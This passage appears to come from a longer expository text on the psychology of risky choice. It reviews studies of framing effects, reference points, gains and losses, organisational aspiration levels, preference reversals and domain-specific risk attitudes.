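Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal among university faculty and physicians as well as students, although they gave no figures. Professionals often decide on behalf of others. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) found almost no sign that financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders handled risk differently when choosing for someone else. The study used problems based on the participants' own work.

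In nearly all of this research, people choose between a sure thing and an all-or-nothing gamble. *Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options* points out that both seem rare in real life, where the safer option usually carries some risk.

### Reference points and gist

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by a shift in the reference point. People who read "200 people will be saved" compare that outcome with everyone dying and count the survivors as gains, while people who read "400 people will die" compare it with everyone living and count the deaths as losses. The value function is curved so that each additional life saved or lost counts for less, which favors the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. With the 1992 formulas, saving 600 people is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, and a one-third chance gets a weight of about 0.34, so the gamble is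 worth about 88% as much as the sure option (2.6 × 0.34). When the outcomes are described as deaths, the same formulas make the gamble about 81% as bad as the sure option. The formulas describe choices about money, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, explains these choices without the curve. According to this theory, people take in the numbers but prefer to decide using the gist, the simplest meaning that separates the options. In the version about lives saved, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved". The only difference is the possibility of saving nobody, so people choose the sure option. In the version about deaths, the sure option becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes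 "some people will die or nobody will die". The difference is now the possibility that nobody dies, so people gamble. They use the numbers only if the gist doesn't favor either option.

Both theories predict the usual result in the disease problem, so researchers distinguish between them with truncation experiments, which delete part of the gamble's description. One scenario concerns a disease that threatens 12 species of fish. Under the sure option, 4 species will survive. The gamble has a 1/3 probability that all 12 survive and a 2/3 probability that none do. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so deleting the statement that none may survive should change nothing. In fuzzy-trace theory, that statement is the whole reason to avoid the gamble. Without it, both options are described only as some fish surviving, so the framing effect should disappear.

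Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who each answered questions about four environmental problems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated it with 1,119 people in China in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021). The table shows the percentage of choices that were for the gamble.

| Description of the gamble | 2010, gains | 2010, losses | 2021, gains | 2021, losses |
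|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Without the zero outcome ("none survive" or "none die") | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| With only the zero outcome | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

The middle row supports fuzzy-trace theory. When the zero outcome was missing, the framing effect vanished in both experiments, which prospect theory doesn't explain. The last row doesn't distinguish between the theories, since both predict a large effect when only the zero outcome is left. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they set the probability at 25%, 47% or 72%, and when the gamble's expected value was about a fifth higher or lower than the sure option's.

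However, these deletions also make the gamble ambiguous. Someone who reads only that all 12 species survive with probability 1/3 has to guess what happens otherwise, and might guess that six survive, or ten. A defender of prospect theory could answer that people who make such guesses are valuing a different gamble from the one the experimenters intended.

### When both options are complete

The original problem describes both outcomes of the gamble but only part of the sure option. For the sure option, it gives either the 200 people who live or the 400 who die, so readers can take "200 saved" to mean "at least 200". According to Kühberger, the framing effect disappeared in earlier studies when the sure option stated both numbers. If so, the effect would come from what the descriptions leave out, and moving the reference point would not be enough to produce it.

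DeKay and Dou tested this more thoroughly in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024). They described each option by its good side, its bad side or both, which makes nine combinations for gains and nine for losses. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, whom he matched to the census on most characteristics. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows four comparisons from the repeat and illustrates the wording with numbers from the original disease problem.

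| Gain version (sure option / gamble) | Chose gamble | Loss version (sure option / gamble) | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / both outcomes | 24% | 400 die / both outcomes | 48% |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved / both outcomes | 25% | 200 do not die and 400 die / both outcomes | 35% |
| 200 saved / 2/3 chance none saved | 11% | 400 die / 1/3 chance none die | 82% |
| 400 not saved / 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62% | 200 do not die / 2/3 chance 600 die | 21% |

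Changing which facts were mentioned widened the gap to 71 points in the third row and reversed the usual pattern in the last row, where people gambled more in the gain version. But a gap of 10 points remained in the second row, where no facts were missing. The gap was 24 points with the standard wording, so more than half of the standard effect in this experiment came from incomplete descriptions. The earlier studies may have missed the remaining gap because they typically had fewer than 100 people in the relevant comparison, while DeKay had 477.

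The second row is a problem for fuzzy-trace theory. With complete descriptions, each wording contains one contrast that favours the sure option and another that favours the gamble, so the theory predicts no framing effect. A shift in the reference point could explain the remaining 10 points, since one version is still worded in terms of saving and the other in terms of dying. But prospect theory has no rule for what people infer from a missing fact, so it cannot explain why the gap varies so much from row to row.

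DeKay's preferred explanation builds on the explicated valence account of the psychologists Tombu and Mandel, in which people compare how good or bad each option's description sounds. A description scores 1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. The higher the gamble's score relative to the sure option's, the more people choose the gamble. The gamble scores 0 in both standard versions, while the sure option scores 1 in the gain version and −1 in the loss version. With complete descriptions, both options score 0, so this account also fails to predict the 10 points.

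DeKay's revision assumes that the word "not" softens a statement, so that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". In the version that best fits the data, a complete description of the sure option scores 0.39 when worded in terms of saving and −0.39 when worded in terms of dying. The gamble still scores 0, so this version predicts a small framing effect. DeKay had not specified it before running the experiment, which is a reason for caution. But with the same degree of softening, it also predicted choices in both 2024 samples better than competing models did.

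Animals show a similar effect, which wording cannot explain. In a 2002 experiment that Kühberger describes, Marsh and Kacelnik accustomed starlings to receiving either one food pellet or seven, then had them choose between four guaranteed pellets and an even chance of two or six. The birds took more risks when they expected seven, which made four a disappointment. A reference point can therefore change without any words, although these birds had different histories as well as different expectations.

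People may also differ in which process they rely on. In a 2023 study, Huizenga and colleagues turned four explanations of the framing effect into precise models and tested them against each other. Most people's choices fitted a model that combined ideas from more than one of these.

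## How recent results and targets change risk taking

The starlings that were used to seven pellets gambled when offered four, and people who have just lost money or fallen behind a target may do something similar. Prospect theory has no rule for when the reference point moves, so someone who lost £100 this morning might measure gains and losses from what they had at the start of the day or from what they have now.

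In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) show how much this matters with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000. They use Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function without the probability weights.

| What the person had expected | Reference point | How they see the two prizes | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| About €50,000 | €50,000 | Losing €25,000 or gaining €25,000 | €44,169 |
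| Much more | €75,000 | Losing €50,000 or breaking even | €52,255 |
| Much less | €25,000 | Breaking even or gaining €50,000 | €47,745 |

A person who still thinks of €75,000 as theirs sees only losses, and would turn down a guaranteed €52,000 for a gamble worth €50,000 on average. A person who had expected very little sees no losses, so loss aversion doesn't discourage them from gambling, and they need less compensation for the risk than someone who had expected €50,000. If the reference point lags behind events, then, both bad luck and good luck make people more willing to gamble. If the reference point adjusted immediately, all three would value the gamble at €44,169.

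### After a win or a loss

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) ran experiments with real money and found that people took more risk after a gain. They called this the house-money effect, because a gambler who is ahead may feel that the chips still belong to the casino. Suppose someone has just won £30 and can toss a coin to win or lose £9. If they lose, they are still £21 up and can think of the result as a smaller win.

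Thaler and Johnson found that people usually took less risk after a loss, but found a gamble especially attractive if it could win back everything they had lost. This is called the break-even effect. For someone who has just lost £30, the coin toss for £9 would leave them at least £21 down, but a one-in-three chance of £30 could bring them back to zero.

Prospect theory alone doesn't predict this pattern. If losers still measure results from where they stood before the loss, the theory's curve for losses implies that they should welcome the £9 coin toss too. If they measure from where they stand now, the earlier loss should make no difference. Thaler and Johnson proposed instead that people combine results selectively. In their account, people subtract a later loss from an earlier win and let a full recovery cancel an earlier loss, but they feel a new loss in full when it follows an old one.

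Horse-race bettors behave in much the same way. According to *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, they made riskier bets after gains, mostly with money they had won, and safer bets after losses. They also liked to break even, but this preference didn't necessarily lead them to make riskier bets.

The house-money effect may be less common than its fame suggests. Researchers have used the name for greater risk taking both after winning an earlier gamble and after being given money by an experimenter. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates the two and reports that windfalls consistently made people more tolerant of risk, while earlier winnings had this effect much less often. Some of the reported effect may therefore come from the fee people receive for turning up.

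### A game show with large prizes

Post and colleagues studied choices on the Dutch version of the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where the stakes are larger than any laboratory could afford. The game takes almost no skill. A contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which hold between €0.01 and €5 million and about €400,000 on average. She then opens the others in stages. After each stage, a banker offers to buy her briefcase, and she either accepts or continues. The first offer is usually below 10% of the average remaining prize, and later offers approach 100%.

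The data cover 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Post and colleagues classed contestants as losers if their prospects would still be poor after a lucky next pick, and as winners if their prospects would still be good after an unlucky one. In the Dutch game, winners accepted the banker's offer in 25% of their decisions and losers in only 14%, compared with 31% for contestants in neither group. Losers accepted least often even though the banker made them relatively generous offers. In the German and American games, losers and winners also accepted less often than other contestants.

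Frank, a Dutch contestant, opened the briefcase with the last large prize, €500,000, and the average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He later refused an offer of 105% of the average. In the last round he refused a certain €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, worth €5,005 on average, and won €10. Susanne, a German contestant who had been lucky, refused €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000. Post and colleagues call this risk seeking too, but the offer equaled the gamble's expected value, so a risk-neutral person might have done the same.

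Losers play for smaller sums than winners, and people may mind risk less when less is at stake. That would help explain why losers take more risks, but it makes winners' risk taking harder to explain, since they play for more. To separate luck from stakes, Post and colleagues had students play for real money in a classroom. They divided the Dutch prizes by 10,000 for one group and by 1,000 for another. Both groups stopped after 6.9 rounds on average, although one played for ten times as much. In the group with the smaller prizes, students with middling luck accepted 21% of offers, winners 19% and losers 3%.

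This is much better evidence about losers than about winners, whose acceptance rate was only 2 percentage points below the neutral group's in the classroom and 6 points below it on Dutch television. Those raw percentages also don't adjust for the banker's offers. When Post and colleagues included the offers, a model with a slow-moving reference point correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility theory. They don't claim to have refuted expected utility, because an unusual utility curve that shifted with earlier results might also fit. Andersen and colleagues, who studied the British version of the show, estimated no loss aversion, so the value function may not be the right explanation.

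### Paper losses and realised losses

By the time of the game show study, some researchers had found that people take more risk after losing, and others had found that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that both were right, and that the response depends on whether the loss is final. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when they sell.

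*A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) describes the first of Imas's experiments, in which participants made four investment decisions in a row. After the third, some of the people who had lost money had to hand the cash to the experimenter, while others only heard how much they had lost. Those who had paid invested less in the fourth round, while those who had only heard their losses invested more. The explanation is that people keep a mental account for a run of gambles. While the account is open, they count past losses together with the next result, which might cancel those losses. Paying closes the account, and the reference point moves to the person's current position.

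Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated this experiment with 203 people. In each round, participants could stake up to €2 on the roll of a die. One number paid seven times the stake and the other five paid nothing. After losses, people who had settled up staked 16 cents less than people who hadn't (38 cents less in the original experiment), but this difference was not statistically significant. After gains, they staked 22 cents less, which was significant. People with paper gains almost never staked more than they had won, which fits the house-money effect. The replication supports the idea that settling up makes people more careful, but people with paper losses didn't raise their stakes as Imas's participants had.

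The type of gamble also matters. The die game is positively skewed, meaning it offers a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a small loss. Someone who is €3 down can break even by winning a 50-cent bet. With an even-money bet, they would have to stake €3, which is more than the €2 limit. In two further experiments with 304 people, Merkle and colleagues found no significant realisation effect for symmetric or negatively skewed lotteries. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, studied people who tended to choose negatively skewed gambles. They took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the results were final.

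Zhang and colleagues cite some support from outside the laboratory, a study by Flepp, Meier and Franck of visitors to a Swiss casino. The visitors took more risk after losses during a visit, but less on their next visit if they had lost overall on the previous one. The gap between visits may have closed the mental account, although a night's sleep or having less money would also make people careful.

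Zhang and colleagues tested the idea as a way to reduce loss chasing. They gave 689 gamblers a series of nine bets. After the sixth, half of them had to withdraw their remaining money from one simulated gambling website and deposit it on another. This reduced the next bet among people without gambling problems but had no significant effect on people with gambling problems or at risk of them. Everyone received the same flat fee regardless of how their bets turned out, so they lost no real money, and a real withdrawal might have worked better.

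People also fail to foresee how a loss will change their risk taking. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) studied the records of about 190,000 traders at an online brokerage that makes traders name, whenever they buy, the loss and the gain at which they will sell. Most planned to sell after a fairly small loss and to wait for a larger gain. But they moved the loss limit further away once they were losing, and sold before reaching the gain limit when they were winning.

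Planning when to stop can make a gamble more attractive. Suppose someone bets £10 a time on a fair coin and intends to stop when they are £10 down or £30 up. If they can play for long enough, they have a 25% chance of winning £30 and a 75% chance of losing £10. The bet is still fair, but it now has a positive skew, like a lottery ticket, and people tend to overweight small chances of large gains. In experiments with 2,621 people, Heimer and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept a fair gamble as part of a long sequence than on its own. Over 80% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, but in practice they were more likely to stop after winning. Adding binding limits led more people to start, which suggests that some of them knew they might not keep to the plan. But limits that people could ignore led just as many to start, and most of those people then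 ignored them.

### Surrounding choices and first menus

The choices around a decision can change it even when luck plays no part. Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016), in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, asked students which of two imaginary coin tosses with equal expected values they preferred. In one pair, the first toss would win or lose $100 and the second would win or lose $50. The students saw the same 18 pairs three times. In the middle round, some students also saw pairs with only gains, and others saw pairs with only losses.

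Students surrounded by gains chose the safer toss more often in the original pairs, and students surrounded by losses chose the riskier one more often. These tendencies continued in the last round, after the extra pairs were removed. This pattern is the opposite of the house-money effect. In most studies of that effect, people who are ahead have also just won, and they may take more risk because they feel lucky. Schneider and colleagues kept the chance of the better result at half throughout, so students who were accumulating gains didn't win their gambles more often than the others. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the students who credited their gains to good luck took less risk. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people carry over a goal, such as protecting what they have, from the surrounding choices.

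Shapiro, Price and Mitchell (2020), in *Carryover of domain-dependent risk preferences in a novel decision-making task*, found something similar in a test of skill. Participants glimpsed a picture, tried to pick it out from three similar ones, and then decided whether to bet on their answer. In gain rounds, they could take 5 points for certain or bet for 10 points or nothing. In loss rounds, they could give up 5 points for certain or bet and risk losing 10. They bet more in the loss rounds. When the rounds switched, their earlier betting tendencies carried over, more strongly for those who had started with losses. In the first experiment, with 498 students, starting with gains had no significant effect on later bets in loss rounds.

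Shapiro and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Yechiam, Zahavi and Arditi that found no carry-over of risk taking. Participants had to learn from experience what two unlabelled buttons paid. Their habit of switching between the buttons did carry over, and this habit was stronger after losses. So the effect is not general, and it may depend on whether people can see the odds before they choose.

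People can also judge a risk against the other risks they are offered. In *Robust, domain‐specific effects of prior context in risk preferences for pension choice*, Bird and Harris (2018) had people choose between pairs of pension funds that were either all high-risk or all low-risk. When they later chose from a wider range, those who had started with high-risk funds preferred riskier ones. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect. *Relativistic financial decisions* reports that choices about saving and investment risk also depended on the range of options people saw. Of several measures of risk aversion, only the simplest and most direct helped predict these choices. A financial adviser who first asks a client to choose among three cautious funds is therefore likely to influence how much risk the client chooses next.

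### Managers and performance targets

Organisations have reference points too, such as budgets, sales targets or last year's profits. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), by James March and Zur Shapira, studied how managers think about risk, drawing partly on Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. Most of the executives thought of risk as the chance of a bad outcome and didn't count uncertainty about how good a result might be. They cared more about how much they could lose than about the probability of losing it. They also thought that a manager should take fewer risks when things were going well and more when the organisation was missing its targets.

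March had already helped develop a theory that predicts this. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), he and the economist Richard Cyert argued that managers search for solutions when performance falls below an aspiration level, the result they regard as satisfactory. They base this level on the firm's past results and those of comparable firms. A firm can therefore fall below its aspiration level while its profits are rising, if its rivals' profits are rising faster.

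Early evidence came from company accounts. In 1980 Edward Bowman found that, within most industries, firms with higher average returns had less variable returns, although finance theory predicts that investors will demand higher returns for more risk. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas later split firms at their industry's typical return. Returns were more variable among the worse performers in the lower group, as prospect theory would suggest, and among the better performers in the upper group. But accounts are a poor measure of managers' attitudes to risk, because one disastrous year both lowers a firm's average return and makes its returns more variable. The two can therefore be linked even if the managers never chose a gamble.

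Studies of particular decisions avoid this problem. In *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), Henrich Greve examined when American radio stations changed their format, such as from one style of music to another. Stations were more likely to change when their audience share was below their aspiration level. Changing format is closer to a deliberate risk, since it may drive away a station's remaining listeners. However, a station with a failing format has less to lose and more to gain by replacing it, so its managers may be choosing the option with the higher expected value, with no change in their attitude to risk.

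### Firms that become rigid under threat

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton made the opposite prediction in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that when a serious threat appears, people in an organisation take in less information and rely on what they already believe, while senior managers centralise decisions and tighten budgets. The organisation then falls back on its most familiar routines. This can work well if the threat is familiar, such as an ordinary recession, but it can work badly if the market has changed and the old routines are part of the problem.

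The two predictions conflict only if missing a target is the same as facing a threat, and often it isn't. A large company that misses its profit target by 5% has a problem to solve, while a small one may have trouble paying its staff. Pino Audia and Greve tested this with Japanese shipbuilders in *Less Likely to Fail* (2006), where the risky decision was whether to expand a factory. Performance below the aspiration level reduced expansion among small firms, but either had no effect or increased it among large ones. This supports the view that poor results encourage risk taking mainly when a firm can survive a failed gamble. However, small firms may also find it harder to borrow after a bad year, and a firm that can't raise the money to expand will look cautious whatever its managers want.

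March and Shapira reached a similar view in a 1992 model with two reference points, a performance target and a survival point at which the firm's resources run out. In the model, risk taking depends on which point managers focus on. A manager below target takes more risk when focused on the target, but may take less when focused on bankruptcy. This can reconcile the conflicting findings, but it is hard to test unless researchers can observe managers' focus separately from their decisions.

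### When a threshold makes gambling sensible

A change in risk taking can also be the best response to a change in circumstances. For example, an agent that needs 10 points to survive might have to choose between a sure 8 points and a 50% chance of 16. Both options are worth 8 points on average, but the agent will die if it takes the sure 8 and has a 50% chance of surviving if it gambles, so it should gamble. If it needs only 8 points, the sure option guarantees survival and the gamble still gives only a 50% chance, so it should take the sure 8.

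The agent's preferences are the same in both cases. It values points only because they help it survive. Its utility is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, and it maximises expected utility. Recent results can change its choice for the same reason. If the agent needs 10 points and found 2 this morning, it needs 8 more and should play safe, but if it found nothing, it should gamble. An observer who saw only the two choices might conclude that a bad morning had made the agent reckless.

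A threshold justifies a gamble only if falling short of it really makes a big difference. The break-even effect looks like a response to such a threshold, but nothing in the account of Frank's game suggests that €6,000 was useless to him and €10,000 was not. A firm is in a different position if it has £10 million of debt due tomorrow and can choose between £8 million for certain and an even chance of £16 million or nothing. Its owners may lose the company unless they gamble. The gamble is rational for them partly because the lenders bear much of the loss. The lenders would get £8 million from the sure option but only £5 million on average from the gamble, because they receive at most the £10 million they are owed.

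Biologists have applied the same reasoning to animals that must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. In 1981 David Stephens derived what biologists call the energy-budget rule, which says that an animal should avoid risk if its expected intake is above its requirement and seek risk if its expected intake is below it. If the day's intake follows a normal distribution, the probability of starving is

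P(starving) = Φ((R − μ) / σ)

where R is the amount the animal needs, μ its expected intake, σ the standard deviation of its intake and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of falling below a given point. Suppose a bird needs 100 seeds and can feed at a steady patch, where σ is 5, or an unpredictable one, where σ is 20. If it expects 110 seeds at either patch, its chance of survival is about 98% at the steady patch and 69% at the unpredictable one. If it expects 90, its chances are about 2% and 31%.

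Thomas Caraco and colleagues had reported this switch in yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, in 1980. The birds chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. They preferred the fixed number when they could expect to meet their energy needs and the variable number when they could not. Later experiments with other species have been less consistent. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed them in 1996 and found that animals usually avoided variable amounts of food and preferred variable delays before receiving it. Changing whether the animals could expect to meet their energy needs often did not reverse these preferences.

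People can follow the rule when someone sets the threshold for them. In a small experiment that Cynthia Pietras and Timothy Hackenberg published in 2001, participants kept their earnings only if they reached a set threshold. They mostly chose fixed payments when these were enough to reach it, and variable payments otherwise.

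## Whether one person has one risk attitude

Wording, losses and targets may disturb an underlying risk attitude that each person carries from one decision to the next. If so, two measurements of the same person in neutral conditions should roughly agree. Researchers have tested this by changing the elicitation method (the procedure for measuring a risk attitude) and by comparing the same person's decisions in different areas of life.

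### Six measurements of the same people

Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults six tests of risk taking, all with real money at stake. In the balloon task, people earned money each time they pumped a balloon on a screen, but lost it if the balloon burst. In the card task, they turned over cards that could add money or take it away. In the other four tests, they chose between gambles. The researchers counted the people who took more risk than a risk-neutral person would.

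| Test | Share of people classed as risk-seeking |
|---|---|
| Balloon task | 0% |
| Price lists | 16% |
| Adaptive lotteries | 23% |
| Holt and Laury's lottery pairs | 24% |
| Marbles task | 32% |
| Card task | 79% |

A result of 0% among so many people probably reflects the design of the balloon game more than their attitudes. But the other five tests also gave widely different results. Only 13% of people were classed the same way by all six. When Pedroni and colleagues shuffled the results at random among the participants, 9% still were, because most of the tests class most people as risk-averse. Consistent classifications were therefore only slightly more common than expected by chance.

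Two tests can give different results for how much risk a person takes and still rank people in the same order. The six tests mostly ranked people differently, too. The correlation between two tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 means they put everyone in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

Pedroni and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to three of the tests to check whether people's underlying preferences were stable even if their choices varied. The typical person's estimated loss aversion was 1.64 in the price lists, 1.36 in the adaptive lotteries and 0.43 in the card task, where a loss would count for less than half as much as an equal gain. A person's estimates from one test barely predicted their estimates from another. Skill with numbers didn't explain the disagreement, and most of it remained after correcting for measurement error. Pedroni and colleagues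 suggest that people may construct their preferences as they answer, using different mental strategies for different tests.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Those six tests differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. An older experiment changed little except the form of the answer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

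In one experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. Students who chose the riskier bet put a higher price on the safer one in only 6% of cases.

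Suppose a student chooses the safer bet in this pair but asks $3.90 for it and $7 for the riskier one. If those prices are her certainty equivalents, she should have chosen the riskier bet. Her answers also imply opposite risk attitudes, since taking the safer of two bets with the same expected value looks like risk aversion, while asking $7 for a bet with an expected value of $3.94 looks like risk seeking. Changing her utility curve or decision weights can't reconcile the two answers if she values each bet the same way in both tasks.

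Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. On average, the students' asking prices were $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets and 7 cents below it for the safer ones.

Another experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people put a higher price on the riskier bet, but the size of the prize was almost unrelated to which bet they chose. Possible losses influenced choices but not prices. Eye movements also fit this account, since people look more at probabilities when they choose and more at amounts when they bid.

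In that experiment, people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and they no longer overpriced the riskier bets. When people chose the safer bet, the expected reversal occurred 51% of the time, down from 83%, while the opposite reversal rose to 27%. So some of the original effect came from asking people for selling prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version in which 14 men played the bets for money after long individual instructions and repeated chances to change their minds. When the men chose the safer bet, they still reversed their preference 56% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same kind of reversal among casino customers in Las Vegas.

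The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations that would leave economic theory intact, including that participants distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists. Their own experiments still produced the reversal. When participants chose the safer bet, the reversal occurred 56% of the time if they received a flat fee and 70% of the time if their answers affected their earnings.

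Whether incentives make the reversal stronger, as many economists concluded, depends on the measure. People with money at stake chose the safer bet less often (36% of the time, against 49% for people without), so they had fewer choices to reverse. Reversals made up about a quarter of all answers in both groups. The more cautious conclusion is that paying people did not remove the effect.

Practice may reduce preference reversals. James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996, according to Collins and James (2015), who attribute reversals to the form of the answer combined with some randomness in people's choices. After repetition and feedback, some experiments have found about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, as careless mistakes would produce. A trader who prices similar bets every day might therefore have more consistent preferences than a student who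 prices them once.

### The spacing of a list

Some researchers, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992, have people choose between a gamble and each sure amount on a list, instead of naming a price for the gamble. They work out the certainty equivalent from the point where people switch between the two, but they still have to decide which amounts to list.

In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (2020), Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues showed 240 British adults two kinds of list. For a 1% chance of winning £400, which is worth £4 on average, one list offered seven amounts from £1 to £400, each about 2.7 times the one before. Five of them were above £4. The other list rose in equal steps from £0.40 to £7.60, with three amounts below £4 and three above.

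With the first kind of list, people showed the fourfold pattern, which also depends on whether they price gambles or choose between them. They were risk-averse in 31% of answers about unlikely gains and 82% about likely gains, compared with 68% for unlikely losses and 19% for likely losses. With equal steps, the probability no longer mattered, and people were risk-averse in 87% of cases for gains and 21% for losses. Someone who seemed risk-seeking about unlikely gains with the first list would usually seem risk-averse with the second.

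Kusev and colleagues conclude that uneven spacing creates the fourfold pattern, but their lists also differed in range, and the experiment can't separate the two influences. People may think £7.60 is a high price for the gamble when the list stops there, while £20 looks modest on a list that runs to £400. Either way, the researchers' choice of amounts affected people's answers.

### Reading about the odds and sampling them

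In all these experiments except the balloon task, the researchers gave people information about the odds. People often have to learn odds from experience instead, as a driver learns how often a certain junction is blocked. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two ways of learning in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004).

One group read descriptions of two options. Another group saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing an outcome each time, before making one choice that counted. When the options were a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of 32 points, 48% of the people who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. When the gamble was an 80% chance of 4 points against the same sure 3, 36% of those who read the odds took it, compared with 88% of those who sampled.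 In both problems, people gave the rarer outcome (winning 32 points in the first, getting nothing in the second) more weight when they read about it.

Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. Much of it comes from stopping too soon. The typical person in the 2004 experiment pressed the buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times each. The chance of pressing a button seven times without once seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability is

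0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so almost half of the people who sample this way never see the 32 points. As far as they know, they are choosing between a button that always pays 3 and one that always pays nothing. Like the neighbour who refused insurance because a fire seemed unlikely, they may take the sure 3 because of their beliefs and not their attitude to risk.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), combined data on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that the gap is robust, that its size depends on the structure of the problem, and that small samples are its largest cause. But the gap persisted when sampling error was close to zero. When one option was safe, there were also signs that people weight probabilities differently after sampling them. So most of the gap may come from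 differences in information, but the rest seems to come from how people learn the odds.

Results from described gambles apply less well to risks that people learn about from experience. The certainty equivalents for 5% chances in the fourfold pattern came from people who read the probability. Someone who has run a machine for years without an accident may give a 5% chance of one much less weight.

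### Different areas of life

The methods above mostly involve small sums of money. Outside the laboratory, people also take risks with their health, reputation and safety, and someone who is bold in one area may be timid in another.

In 2002, Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, a questionnaire that asks how likely people are to do various risky things. It covers financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks, and divides financial risks into investing and gambling. The American students who answered it were not consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking across these areas. *Domain Effects and Financial Risk Attitudes* (Vlaev, Kusev and colleagues, 2010) describes a later study by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues, which used the scale with people who take unusual risks in one area. Bungee jumpers, for example,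 could be quite cautious with money.

Weber and her colleagues also asked people how risky each activity seemed and how much they expected to gain from it. They then related these ratings to the likelihood of doing it:

likelihood = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The number b measures how much a given amount of perceived risk puts someone off, which is closer to the everyday meaning of a risk attitude. A skydiver might have a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. If she gives skydiving a benefit of 5 and a risk of 2, it scores 3. If she gives shares a benefit of 3 and a risk of 4, they score −1. She therefore skydives but keeps her savings in the bank, even though the same a and b apply to both decisions.

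Weber and her colleagues found roughly this. Differences between areas were associated more with differences in perceived risks and benefits than with differences in b. The same was true of differences between men and women, who differed in every area except social risk. The finding suggests that much apparent inconsistency is a difference in judgments about what is dangerous and what is worthwhile.

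The direction of cause is less clear. Someone who enjoys skydiving may call it safe because she enjoys it. *The Relevance of Subjective Benefits in Risky Choice Across ten Domains* gives some reason to doubt that the ratings reflect knowledge. Its 226 participants' beliefs about risks and returns did not match the real ranking of costs and benefits in statistical databases. The benefits they perceived still influenced the risks they took, while their prospect-theory parameters were mostly unrelated to those risks.

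A person's attitude to risk can differ even between financial decisions. Vlaev and colleagues offered 76 students similar gambles presented as seven financial decisions. The students' choices fell into three groups: pensions, salaries and simple chances to win; investments and mortgages; and insurance and plain losses. The sample is small, the money was imaginary, and the split between insurance and pensions may only reflect the familiar difference between losses and gains. Still, someone's choice of mortgage may not be a reliable guide to how they feel about insurance.

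### Insurance and pension choices

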